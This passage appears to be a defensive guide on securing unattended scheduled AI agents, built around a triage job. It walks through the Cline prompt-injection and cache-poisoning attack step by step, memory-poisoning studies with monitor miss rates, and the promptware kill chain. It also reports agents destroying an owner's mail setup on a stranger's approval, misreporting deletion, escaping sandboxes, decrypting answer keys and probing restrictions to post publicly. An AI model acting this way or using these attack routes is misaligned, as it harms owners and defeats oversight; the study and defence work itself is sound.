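The owner then has to rely on containment, which means limiting what the agent can do instead of checking each action. Anthropic puts containment before supervision, and it publishes a reference container for running Claude Code unattended without approvals. Its sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files and write in its workspace but denies network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The triage job, however, needs network access to reach a mailbox, an issue tracker and a chat channel. A container would protect the owner's other files, but not the mail.

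Containment can also fail when it allows exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, so a tired user can approve a command to run outside it. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. That suits an unattended job, since nobody would be there to grant one.

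| Software | A risky action with nobody present | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, commands on the host | Goes ahead by default; with prompts on, the run waits for an answer | Prompt mode, fallback setting, standing grants |
| Hermes | Blocks commands that match its list | `cron_mode`, the permanent list, deny rules |
| Claude Code in auto mode | A classifier allows or blocks it | A sandbox or container around the agent |
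| Codex apps in an OpenClaw job | Stops if the app needs approval | The app's approval policy |

### Tool limits for each job

If a job doesn't have a tool, nobody needs to approve its use of that tool. OpenClaw caps the tools available to jobs that an agent creates, but a job that an operator creates without a tool list gets every tool. An owner who creates the triage job at the command line can therefore end up with a less restricted job than if they had asked an agent for it in a chat. The `--tools` option fixes this unless the list includes `exec`, which runs other programs.

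The cap limits an agent-created job to the tools available in the conversation that created it, so if that chat gave the agent a terminal and a browser, the job may keep both. Jobs created before OpenClaw introduced stored tool policies keep their old behaviour until someone edits the policy or recreates the job, so updating OpenClaw doesn't restrict their tool access.

In Nous Research's Hermes, a job's own `enabled_toolsets` list replaces the general list for scheduled runs instead of narrowing it. An owner who switches off the terminal for scheduled runs still needs to check whether any job with its own list allows it. If Hermes can't read the general settings, the run fails so that it doesn't continue with every tool. By contrast, OpenClaw treats the stored cap for Codex apps as an upper limit and narrows it at each run to match the current policy.

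Approval prompts and the agent's tool lists don't apply to an OpenClaw job that holds a command payload, which is a shell command the scheduler runs directly on the Gateway's machine without starting a model. Creating such a job requires administrator permission, and OpenClaw's *Manage automations* directs owners to use the command line or the programming interface.

However, a verified owner can ask an agent in chat to run or edit any existing job. Each operation uses a single-use permit that expires after 60 seconds. OpenClaw doesn't accept a display name as proof of ownership.

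Command payloads can make a job safer, because fixed code doesn't follow instructions in an email. The triage agent could edit the task file without terminal access, and a command payload could then commit the file to the repository. This only helps if the agent can't edit the script that the payload runs, since it could otherwise use the script to get around its own limits.

Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Code. A repository could include a settings file with a command, which Claude Code ran at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

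### Creating a job paused or enabled

Hermes lets an owner create a job in a paused state with the `--paused` option, which isn't the default. Hermes then stores the job without a next run time and records that it is awaiting approval unless the owner gives another reason. This avoids the short gap in which a job could start if the owner created it first and paused it afterwards. Nous Research warns that the option is not a security boundary against an operator who can run jobs, because "Run now" still works on a paused job.

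In OpenClaw's procedure, the agent restates the job, gets the owner's agreement and runs a visible test. The procedure deliberately leaves the new job enabled because, OpenClaw explains, the scheduler supervises only enabled jobs. If an enabled job fails, the owner gets a notice, and after repeated errors the scheduler disables the job and records the reason. A disabled job gets none of this and doesn't appear in the default list. If a new job were left disabled and the owner forgot to confirm it, it would never run and nobody would find out why. OpenClaw considers that worse than a job that runs and visibly fails.

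Hermes's health check, `hermes cron doctor`, has a similar gap because it examines only active jobs. A backup or security alert job that silently never runs can do real damage, but the triage job's owner would notice the missing digest within a day or two.

OpenClaw's argument is weaker when a job does the wrong thing without producing an error, such as posting a private contract to the shared channel, because OpenClaw's supervision responds to errors. The test run can cause the same harm because it uses real tools and delivers to a real conversation. A job that only writes a summary for its owner can reasonably start enabled, but one that edits shared files or posts to other people is safer paused until someone has checked its tools, skills and delivery target.

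The owner can also combine the two methods by creating the job paused, testing it on a copy of the repository with a private chat as the target, then switching to the real settings and resuming it. Anthropic recommends a similar trial with fake data for outside tools it hasn't reviewed. A calendar reminder keeps the owner from forgetting the job.

### Unclear instructions and guesses

Nous Research gives "Check on that server issue" as an example of a bad job prompt. A run that starts with an empty conversation has no information about which server or issue the writer meant. Nous Research's better version specifies the server, the user account, the command to run and the web address to test.

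The triage prompt could go wrong less obviously. "Clear out finished tasks" might mean archiving them or deleting them. In a chat, the agent could ask which. In an isolated OpenClaw run, the agent should deliver a result and not a question, so it may pick one meaning and act on it. The owner can override that rule in the job prompt by telling the agent to leave unclear items alone and list them in the digest, so the owner can decide what to do with them later that morning.

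Hermes gives the agent a way to report that the work wasn't done. If the first line of its answer consists only of a failure marker, Hermes records the run as failed and notifies the owner. This depends on the agent recognising its own failure, and the evidence suggests that agents don't do this reliably.

### What went wrong in *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Some agents had administrator rights, and all could edit their own instruction files. Participants contacted them through email and Discord.

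The email client in that study was disabled after a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. The researcher later asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, so it suggested resetting the whole local email setup and went ahead when the researcher approved. It then reported the secret as deleted, although the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software. Ash did ask for confirmation before the destructive step, but it accepted the answer from someone with no authority over the owner's mail. An approval check in the software could have asked the owner instead.

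Shapira and colleagues also tried four times to trap agents in a loop. The first attempt failed because Ash watched its files for about three minutes, saw no further changes and stopped. In the second, Ash responded to a request to keep checking one file by starting two background scripts with no end condition, then reported that the setup was complete. When someone asked about checking ten files the same way, Ash correctly warned that this would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running. In the third, an agent named Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but recovered after about six minutes.

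In the fourth attempt, Ash and Flux were asked to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Flux also set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. The token bill is small for nine days. For a scheduled job, the background scripts are more worrying because they can continue after the run that started them has ended. If the triage agent left one behind each weekday, the machine would have about 20 after a month.

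Scheduler limits help with some of this. An OpenClaw script payload, which calls the agent's tools from fixed code, can make up to 50 tool calls by default and never more than 200. A recurring OpenClaw job that keeps failing waits longer between retries, up to an hour. Cancelling a Hermes script job stops every process the script started. Cancelling a Hermes agent job is guaranteed only to interrupt the agent at its next checkpoint, so the owner should check for leftover processes.

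A run can also fail because of the model's provider. An agent using Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" when a participant asked about a Hong Kong court case and about research on censorship in language models. A news story in the triage job's inbox could stop a run in the same way, and the owner would see an unexplained failure.

Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined subtasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand a problem to a person. Yet the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Running an agent unattended discourages those questions but doesn't make it better at recognising when it needs a person.

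### Going beyond the task

Stronger models still have this problem. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around unwritten restrictions. Without being asked, its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key.

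OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar case. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring.

IT Brief UK describes one failure in which the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model found a method that improved the results. It had been told to report them only in Slack, but it followed the contest's public rules, which asked participants to submit results on GitHub. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, found one, and opened a pull request in the public repository. Earlier models had also been blocked by the restrictions, but they gave up on that part of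 the task.

This was one long research task, so it can't show how often a short email job would go wrong in the same way. But it weakens the argument for relying on refusals alone, because a persistent agent can treat a refusal as an obstacle. OpenClaw's 60-minute limit on isolated runs would have allowed about as much time as this model needed.

The triage job could face the same conflict between instructions. Its prompt is to post the digest in one channel, but the tracker's public guidelines might include a request for whoever triages an issue to comment on it. An agent that follows the guidelines could post a comment under the owner's name that contains something from the owner's private mail. The owner can prevent this by giving the job a read-only tracker token.

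## What the job can modify

The triage job's owner wants it to change one file, but its credentials may let it change much more. Anthropic separates the likelihood that an agent fails from the damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with every new kind of access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company would have refused that access a year earlier.

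### Whether anyone can undo a change, and who would notice it

An artefact is anything a run can create, change or delete. This includes the agent's own memory, skills and schedules, but other people mostly depend on artefacts outside the agent. For each artefact, the owner can ask whether someone could undo a bad change, who relies on the artefact, and how long it would be before a person looked at it.

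| Artefact | Can someone undo the change? | Who relies on it | When a person would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task file in Git | Yes, from the history, unless a forced push has overwritten it | The owner and colleagues | When somebody misses a task, perhaps weeks later |
| Other local files | Only from a backup | The owner and the programs that read them | The next time someone opens the file |
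| Mailbox | Yes for moved messages, no for sent ones | The owner and correspondents | When a sender asks why nobody replied |
| Build pipeline | Yes for its settings, only partly for software already released | Everyone who installs the software | When a build fails or a user complains |
| Calendar | Yes for the entry, no for cancellations already sent | Everyone invited | When people miss the meeting |
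| Database | From a backup, which may lose later entries | Every program that uses it | At once if a program fails, otherwise at the next audit |
| Cloud resources | A new server can go, but the money is spent; deleted storage may be lost | Staff and customers | Within minutes for an outage, at the next bill for a cost |
| Accounts and permissions | Yes, but not what someone did with the access meanwhile | Everyone whose data the account opens | Possibly not before the next access review |

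People tend to notice large failures first. If the agent deletes the whole repository, a colleague will complain that morning, but a wrong account number in a supplier's record can go unnoticed until the next payment. Meanwhile, other work builds on the mistake. A month after the triage agent wrongly marks a task as finished, about 20 more runs have edited the file. The owner can still restore the entry, but everybody has already missed the deadline. Reviewing the file's changes weekly would limit the delay to five runs.

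### Indirect write access

A job has indirect write access if it can change something that a more powerful process will use later. Suppose a colleague's script updates the company website whenever the task repository changes, and reads its settings from a file next to the task list. The triage agent has no password for the web server, but the script does, so the agent can change the website by editing the settings file.

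To find these paths, the owner can list the programs that read each artefact the job can write, then list what those programs can change, and repeat until nothing further along has more authority than the job. Files that programs execute need the most attention. For example, a package manifest lists the outside software a project needs and can include commands that run during installation.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a defence for agents that propose code. By default, GitHub refuses an agent's changes to package manifests, agent instruction files and the repository's security settings. The owner can instead have GitHub open an issue for a person to review, or remove the restriction. A standard list like this probably wouldn't include the settings file in the website example, which is risky to change only because of how the colleague's script uses it.

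Shared caches are easier to overlook because few people think of a cache as something their job edits. GitHub defines cache poisoning as an attack in which someone uses a low-privilege workflow to plant malicious content in a cache, and a more privileged workflow may then run it.

### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in their code editor or on the command line. On 21 December 2025, the project added a workflow to GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, in which Claude triaged each new issue. The workflow ran whenever someone opened an issue, not on a schedule, but it ran unattended and did much the same work as the triage job.

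The security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in this workflow and published it as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the project's own account. Both describe the same path from an issue to a release:

1. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude a shell.
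2. Instructions in the title could persuade Claude to install a package that the attacker controlled. The package ran its own code during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it.
3. This code had little direct power. The workflow's token could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it exposed directly was a key for Anthropic's model service.
4. The code could also write to the cache that the repository's workflows share. It couldn't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub removes the least recently used ones as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries disappeared, then store poisoned ones under the same names.
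5. At about 02:00 UTC, the scheduled nightly release loaded its packages from the cache. That workflow held the tokens for publishing Cline, which the poisoned packages could steal.

Willison (2026) writes that the triage and release workflows stored packages under the same cache name. The attack didn't depend on this, because any workflow on the default branch could write to the cache under any name, even if it wasn't set up to use caching.

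Cline's nightly release was a test version, but the tokens used to publish it could also publish the production version. The two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used a single package for both versions. Cline had kept the cache out of its production release workflow, but this gave no protection once the nightly workflow exposed equivalent tokens.

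Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without a useful reply. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. However, someone deleted the wrong npm token. The management page that Cline checked showed no active tokens, because the exposed one didn't appear there. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials. He told Cline, which answered that it had revoked every token.

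On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an extra installation step that installed OpenClaw. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the same time and change. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and then revoked the right token.

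Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. The number of affected machines may be quite different, since an automated build can download a package many times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
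|---|---|
| Issue text could make Claude run an attacker's code | Khan did this in a copy of the repository, in every attempt |
| The cache connected triage to the publishing tokens | Khan worked this out from the workflow files, and Rizwan confirms it |
| Someone poisoned the real cache | Several nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February with signs typical of one cache-poisoning tool |
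| The attacker came in through an issue | Not proven; Khan calls it the most obvious path |
| An outsider published version 2.3.0 with the exposed token | Rizwan and the security advisory agree |

*Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database describes the prompt injection as "reportedly exploited". The case shows that a stranger's issue could have led to a release, but nobody has identified the issue that did.

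The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's competition. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, but his success isn't surprising, because the title was part of the prompt rather than a tool result, and installing a helper package looks like ordinary preparation.

Rizwan writes that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and posed no security risk, but Likhith, whose company StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, calls it a dangerous payload because it can run permanently in the background with access to the terminal and the whole disk. The program was genuine, but people who don't know they have it won't update it or limit its access. The attacker could also have used the same token to deliver malware to those machines.

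StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes because a user account had published it, whereas earlier releases had come from the project's build service. The flaw had been open for 50 days. Khan's post mentioned the failed nightly runs, which had by then been visible in Cline's logs for about a week.

Cline has since removed its AI triage and stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release run. In June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a wider fix. Workflows that people without write permission can trigger now get only read access to the default branch's cache.

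The fix should block the path in the Cline case, but it depends on what starts the workflow, not on what the agent reads. GitHub lists scheduled workflows as trusted, so if the triage job ran on GitHub Actions at 07:00, it would read the same strangers' issues and apparently keep its write access to the cache. Its owner can remove that access with `cache-mode`, a newer setting for individual workflows and jobs.

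### Limits that don't depend on the model

The separate user account or container that limits what a job can read also limits which local files it can change. Claude Cowork lets a user mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option stops the agent from deleting a file, but the agent may still be able to replace the text inside. Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The software has to work out where a link leads before it checks the path, or a link inside an allowed folder can lead outside that folder.

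None of this protects the mailbox or other remote services. In Cowork, the virtual machine doesn't limit what local MCP servers can change, because they run outside it.

The token is the main limit on what the job can change remotely. The triage job needs a token that can write to the task repository but can't change its workflows or settings. The owner should also check what the job can reach indirectly. In the Cline case, the triage workflow's token had narrow permissions, but the workflow could still reach the release process through the cache.

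A separate branch keeps the agent's edits apart until someone merges them. A Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, keeps the agent from overwriting a file the owner has open. But an agent that can run Git commands there can alter the repository's other branches, so a worktree isn't a security boundary, and the server should refuse direct pushes to the main branch. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that a successful request for a review doesn't prove that the repository's rules require a person's approval. Many projects test proposed code automatically before anyone reads it, so those tests shouldn't have access to valuable credentials.

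A spending cap is useful when a job can create cloud servers or use paid services, because undoing a change may be easy but doesn't recover the money already spent. The cap has to block further spending, since an alert has no effect until someone reads it. GitHub's agentic workflows, for example, have a daily credit limit that can prevent an agent from starting.

An agent with typed outputs changes nothing outside its workspace directly. It submits structured requests, such as "create an issue with this title", and a separate step carries them out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how agentic workflows do this, on the assumption that an agent will try to write where it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container without secrets and can read from GitHub but not write to it. Its requests stay in a buffer until it exits. Fixed code then discards types of change that the owner hasn't allowed,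 limits the number of each allowed type, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. Finally, a separate job with write permission applies what is left.

By default, a run can create up to one issue, add up to one comment and close up to ten pull requests. The owner can also require an issue to have a certain label before the agent can update it. If the owner omits the list of outputs, GitHub still allows the agent to create one issue. Some outputs, if the owner enables them, can publish content or merge a pull request without a person's review.

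The triage job could use the same design outside GitHub. The agent would return a list of task numbers and new statuses. A short script would check that each task exists, refuse more than ten changes and commit the result. A misled agent could no longer delete the file or edit another one. It could still mark the wrong task as finished, since that is a valid request. The script could catch some of these errors by refusing to close any task whose issue is still open on the tracker.

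### When an action happens twice

Hermes and OpenClaw both guard against starting the same scheduled run twice. Hermes records each attempt in a ledger before the agent starts. If it finds that an attempt was interrupted, it marks the outcome as unknown and never repeats that attempt automatically. It does retry a recurring job after 5, 15 and 30 minutes if a network error kept the job from reaching the model at all, which is safe because the agent hadn't done anything yet.

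A scheduler can record that it started an agent, but it can't always determine which outside actions the agent completed before an interruption. Nous Research therefore writes that its ledger is "not an exactly-once side-effect guarantee". OpenClaw records a delivery attempt before it sends a scheduled message, and it doesn't automatically resend a message whose outcome is unknown. This protection doesn't cover commands, scripts or other tools.

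Suppose a job has to invoice a customer £400 for order 882. The agent calls a billing service, which emails the invoice. The agent then marks the order as invoiced and reports to the owner. On Monday, the machine restarts after the email has gone out but before the agent marks the order.

If this was a one-time job in OpenClaw, OpenClaw may run it again after the restart, because delivery of the final report is recorded as never having begun. The customer would then get a second invoice. If it was a daily job in Hermes, Hermes doesn't repeat the interrupted run. It pauses some interrupted jobs for the owner to review, but otherwise Tuesday's run goes ahead, finds order 882 still unmarked and sends the invoice again. If the owner notices the failure on Monday and starts the job by hand, the second invoice goes out a day earlier. Cancelling the second run helps only if the owner does it before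 the email is sent.

Swapping the steps replaces this error with another. If the agent marks the order first and the machine restarts before the agent sends the invoice, the customer never gets it.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the billing service uses to recognise a repeated request. If the service has already handled "invoice for order 882", it returns the earlier result without sending another invoice. The key has to come from the order, because a key based on the time or the run would change when the job runs again. Fixed code should create the key, since a model might word it differently each time. The service must also store the key at least until the next run, which is 72 hours later if a weekday job is interrupted on a Friday.

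If a service doesn't support such keys, the job can search for an existing invoice before sending one. This catches Tuesday's duplicate but may miss a request still in progress. The job should also record each invoice as soon as it has sent it, so that if a run stops early, the next run repeats at most the last invoice. If the agent waited until the end to record them and the run stopped after 12 invoices, the next run might repeat all 12.

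The triage job has a milder version of this problem. If it adds the same task twice, the file will have two entries, and two colleagues may start on the same bug. Marking a task as finished twice has no further effect. The script can prevent duplicates by adding a task only if the file has none with the same issue number.

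## How one run can change later runs

If Monday's run of the triage job changes a memory file, a skill, the job record or the task file, Tuesday's run starts from the changed version. A mistake on Monday can therefore affect later runs, which the job's owner may not expect, especially if the job uses isolated sessions.

### Where a run can leave something behind

In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe attacks in which an agent stores a stranger's text and acts on it later, when the attacker is no longer involved. They call the path such an attack takes a sleeper channel. An attacker can use four places for this.

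| Place | What a misled run can leave there | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | A false fact or preference | In every later session that loads the file |
| Skill | New or altered instructions | When a job names the skill or the agent chooses it |
| Job table | A new job, or a changed prompt or delivery target | At the set time, without anyone asking |
| Other files | A task entry, a line in `AGENTS.md`, a line in a startup script | When a later run or another program opens the file |

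Maloyan and Namiot sketch two attacks, one using a skill and the other a startup script. In the first, a member of a group chat asks the agent to create a skill. OpenClaw runs group sessions in a sandbox, which by default has no access to the owner's workspace. If the owner has given the sandbox write access, the new skill is saved in the folder from which the owner's private session loads skills. In the second, the owner asks the agent to follow a web guide for setting up a terminal, and the guide's steps include adding a hostile line to a startup script. That line runs whenever the owner opens a terminal, even if the agent is switched off.

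These two sketches depend on steps that Maloyan and Namiot haven't confirmed in the code. The skill attack also needs a setting that isn't the default.

A memory file is the easiest of the four to reach, because the agent needs no terminal or special permission to write a note. Writing down useful facts is also part of its normal work.

### From Monday's email to Thursday's mistake

On Monday, a stranger sends the triage job's owner an email that looks like a routine project update. In it, the stranger falsely claims that the team treats login problems in the old mobile app as duplicates of issue 212. The email contains no instructions for the agent.

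The agent reads the email at 07:00. OpenClaw's markers would label the email as external content at this point. The agent judges that the remark will help it sort future reports and adds a line to its memory file: "Login problems in the old mobile app are duplicates of issue 212." The line doesn't include the email's sender or date. Tuesday's and Wednesday's runs load the line, but no report matches it.

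On Thursday, a customer reports that the old app logged them in to someone else's account. The agent takes the line in its memory as settled policy, so it treats the report as a duplicate and leaves it out of the task file and the digest.

The agent didn't read the stranger's email during Thursday's run, so a classifier checking that run's incoming mail would not catch it. Permission checks don't help either, because the agent only left something out. Deleting the email on Tuesday would have made no difference. If the owner later investigates, Thursday's record shows the agent consulting its own memory, and the owner has to search earlier runs to find out where the remembered line came from.

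### How often documented attacks persist

Security researchers use the term "kill chain" for a model that divides an attack into stages, so that defenders can try to stop it at any of them. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply this to attacks that work through prompts. Their seven stages are:

1. Initial access, when hostile text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation, when the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
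3. Reconnaissance, when the model reveals which tools and data are available.
4. Persistence, when the hostile text survives for later use.
5. Command and control, when the attacker sends new instructions to an agent they have already misled.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective, such as stealing data or running code.

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages they reached. They found persistence in none of the three cases from 2023, five or six of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Their table shows five for 2024, but their text gives both figures.

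The table lists 17 of the 36 attacks as persistent. In nine of these, the hostile text stayed in outside data, such as an email or a shared document, until the application retrieved it again. The owner can end such an attack by deleting the source. In another six, the text reached the application's own long-term memory or settings, where it no longer depended on the source. The other two used a Git repository and a session that stayed open.

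These counts can't show how common persistence is among all attacks, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers. The rise since 2023 may also partly reflect the spread of products with memory.

In one of the 2024 cases, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking certain GitHub issues for new commands. The attacker could then change what ChatGPT did by editing an issue, without having to mislead it again. The triage agent already reads a public issue tracker every weekday, so a similar instruction in its memory could let an attacker send it new commands through that tracker.

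### Background reading that ends up in memory

Monday's false fact mattered only because the agent saved it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents save claims like this, using OpenClaw's heartbeat, the periodic check that runs in the owner's main session. The owner normally doesn't see what the agent reads during a heartbeat, and if nothing needs attention, OpenClaw shows no message.

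The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and planted posts that contained false claims but no instructions. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted invented financial services with hidden risks, and three cited research papers that don't exist. Five OpenClaw agents read the posts. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but each had a different personality, from bold to sceptical.

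In the first experiment, the user asked a related question in the same session, straight after the heartbeat. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the bold agent gave a misled answer 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, which helps attackers because they can easily create several accounts. Web search barely helped, lowering the average across the five agents from about 47% to about 44%.

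An isolated session prevents this kind of carry-over. The other two experiments tested whether the claims survived into a new session through long-term memory. The agents read the most persuasive version of each post and did unrelated tasks. The user then asked them, with varying firmness, to save what they had learned, started a new session and asked a related question. In one experiment the agents read only the planted post, and in the other it was one of 20. The table gives the results without web search.

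| What the user said before the session ended | Only post: saved | Only post: misled later | One of 20: saved | One of 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about saving | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
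| A request to review the session and save useful findings to `MEMORY.md` | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

In the first row, the baseline, the agents saved nothing and none gave a misled answer in the new session, so the wrong answers in the other rows came from memory.

With web search, the highest rate of misled answers fell from 75.6% to 42.2%. The agents still recommended the flawed software versions 60% of the time, despite public security notices warning against them.

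Zhang and colleagues call the loss of a claim's origin "source laundering". An agent that searches the web to answer a question will probably show the user where a claim came from, but if it saved the claim during a heartbeat, it may later present that claim as background knowledge.

The results probably don't give a reliable rate for other agents. Each condition had 45 runs (nine posts for each of five agents), so the 17.8% in the last row represents only eight runs. All the agents used one small model, and another copy of that model judged all the answers, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. They used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. In February, its developers discussed a fix that removes uneventful heartbeats from the conversation record, but the agent would still read outside content in the shared session.

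The row of zeros is the most useful result for a scheduled job, because nobody is there during a triage run to ask the agent to save anything. However, the job prompt or skill may contain a line such as "remember anything useful for next time", which would repeat the save request every morning. Removing that line would remove the trigger that these experiments depended on.

Some setups also save information without being asked. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw can have a model decide what to keep, so the owner should check that setting too.

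### Memory changes the owner doesn't hear about

An attacker can put a request to save something in an email instead of waiting for the owner to ask the agent. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, tested this. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, hid this from the user in its visible reply, and answered differently in a later session because of the memory.

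A set of 108 test cases used a real mail server. In each case, the agent found one hostile email, meant to plant a false memory, among ordinary ones. The false memories covered health, money, computer security, the accuracy of information and disruption of work. In a later session, the user asked an ordinary question whose answer the false memory could affect.

The researchers trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the emails. They tested its emails during training on an imitation agent that showed whether each one had changed the memory and what the user would have seen. A second model scored the results, and the researchers used the scores to train MemGhost. They used 52 cases for training. For each of the other 56, MemGhost wrote one email without any feedback from the agent under attack.

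The researchers compared MemGhost with seven other methods. The simplest was an email that asked the agent to save the false memory silently. The strongest of the seven overall was an automated search that rewrote each email up to 50 times against the imitation agent. The researchers tried this search on only 20 of the 56 cases because it was slow. The first three columns of results cover background checks of the inbox, and the last covers checks the user requested in a chat.

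| Model | Plain request | Automated search | MemGhost, background | MemGhost, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 40.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.6% | 85.0% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5.4% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

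The two Claude models ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, and the others ran in OpenClaw. The same kind of email also worked on agents that MemGhost hadn't been trained to attack. With GPT-5.4, background attacks succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw, a smaller relative of OpenClaw, and in 82.1% on Hermes. When a searchable database called Mem0 replaced the memory files, the attacks succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both OpenClaw and Hermes.

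These rates are far higher than those in general tests of prompt injection. The attack was trained for this one purpose, and a request to remember a fact looks more harmless than a request to send a file away.

The way the researchers chose cases also raised the rates. They started with 200 cases, placed each false memory directly in an OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4, and kept only the cases in which the memory changed the agent's behaviour. In practice, some false memories would have no effect. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter couldn't have stopped it. They didn't cover weeks of use, during which an agent might overwrite or drop the false memory. The models tested are older than Claude Opus 5, which has done much better in general injection tests, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any Opus model.

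Existing defences did poorly. A detector that inspected each email missed 92% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on the agent built with Claude Code.

Asking the agent what it had done exposed the attack better. When the user added "tell me what you checked and what actions you took" to a chat request, the attack's success rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 3.6% on Hermes, though it was still about 20% or higher with the Claude models. The agents still saved the false memories in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 88% on Hermes, but they usually mentioned doing so.

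The triage job's owner could add the same request to the job prompt, so that the digest lists every change to memory. But the researchers tried it only in chats, and the list helps only if the owner reads it and removes the false line. A short script that compares the memory files before and after each run would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

### The scheduler as a confused deputy

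A memory entry can also lead to a new scheduled job. Maloyan and Namiot traced this attack through OpenClaw's source code as of 27 April 2026.

An attacker emails the owner a tip about a useful "daily health check" for their computer. The email says to send the results to a web address that the attacker controls. The agent saves a summary of the tip, including the address, in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to "set up that daily health-check we got the email about". The agent finds the summary and creates a job that sends its results to the attacker.

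OpenClaw lets only the owner use the scheduling tool, so the attacker couldn't have created this job directly. But the request came from the owner, and OpenClaw accepts any ordinary web address as the destination. The owner can see that the agent is creating a job, but may not realise that a stranger supplied the address. OpenClaw's usual test run after creating a job delivers a real result, so it would send the first report to the attacker straight away.

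Once the job exists, the scheduler starts it every day with the owner's authority, after checking that it is active and due. In the web summary of *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), Maloyan and Namiot write that the scheduler checks whether the job was queued when it should check whether the owner authorised this particular action. This makes the scheduler a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it has no way to check whose purpose the job serves.

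OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands don't close this gap. They don't cover the scheduling tool, and they show the owner a command but not where its contents came from.

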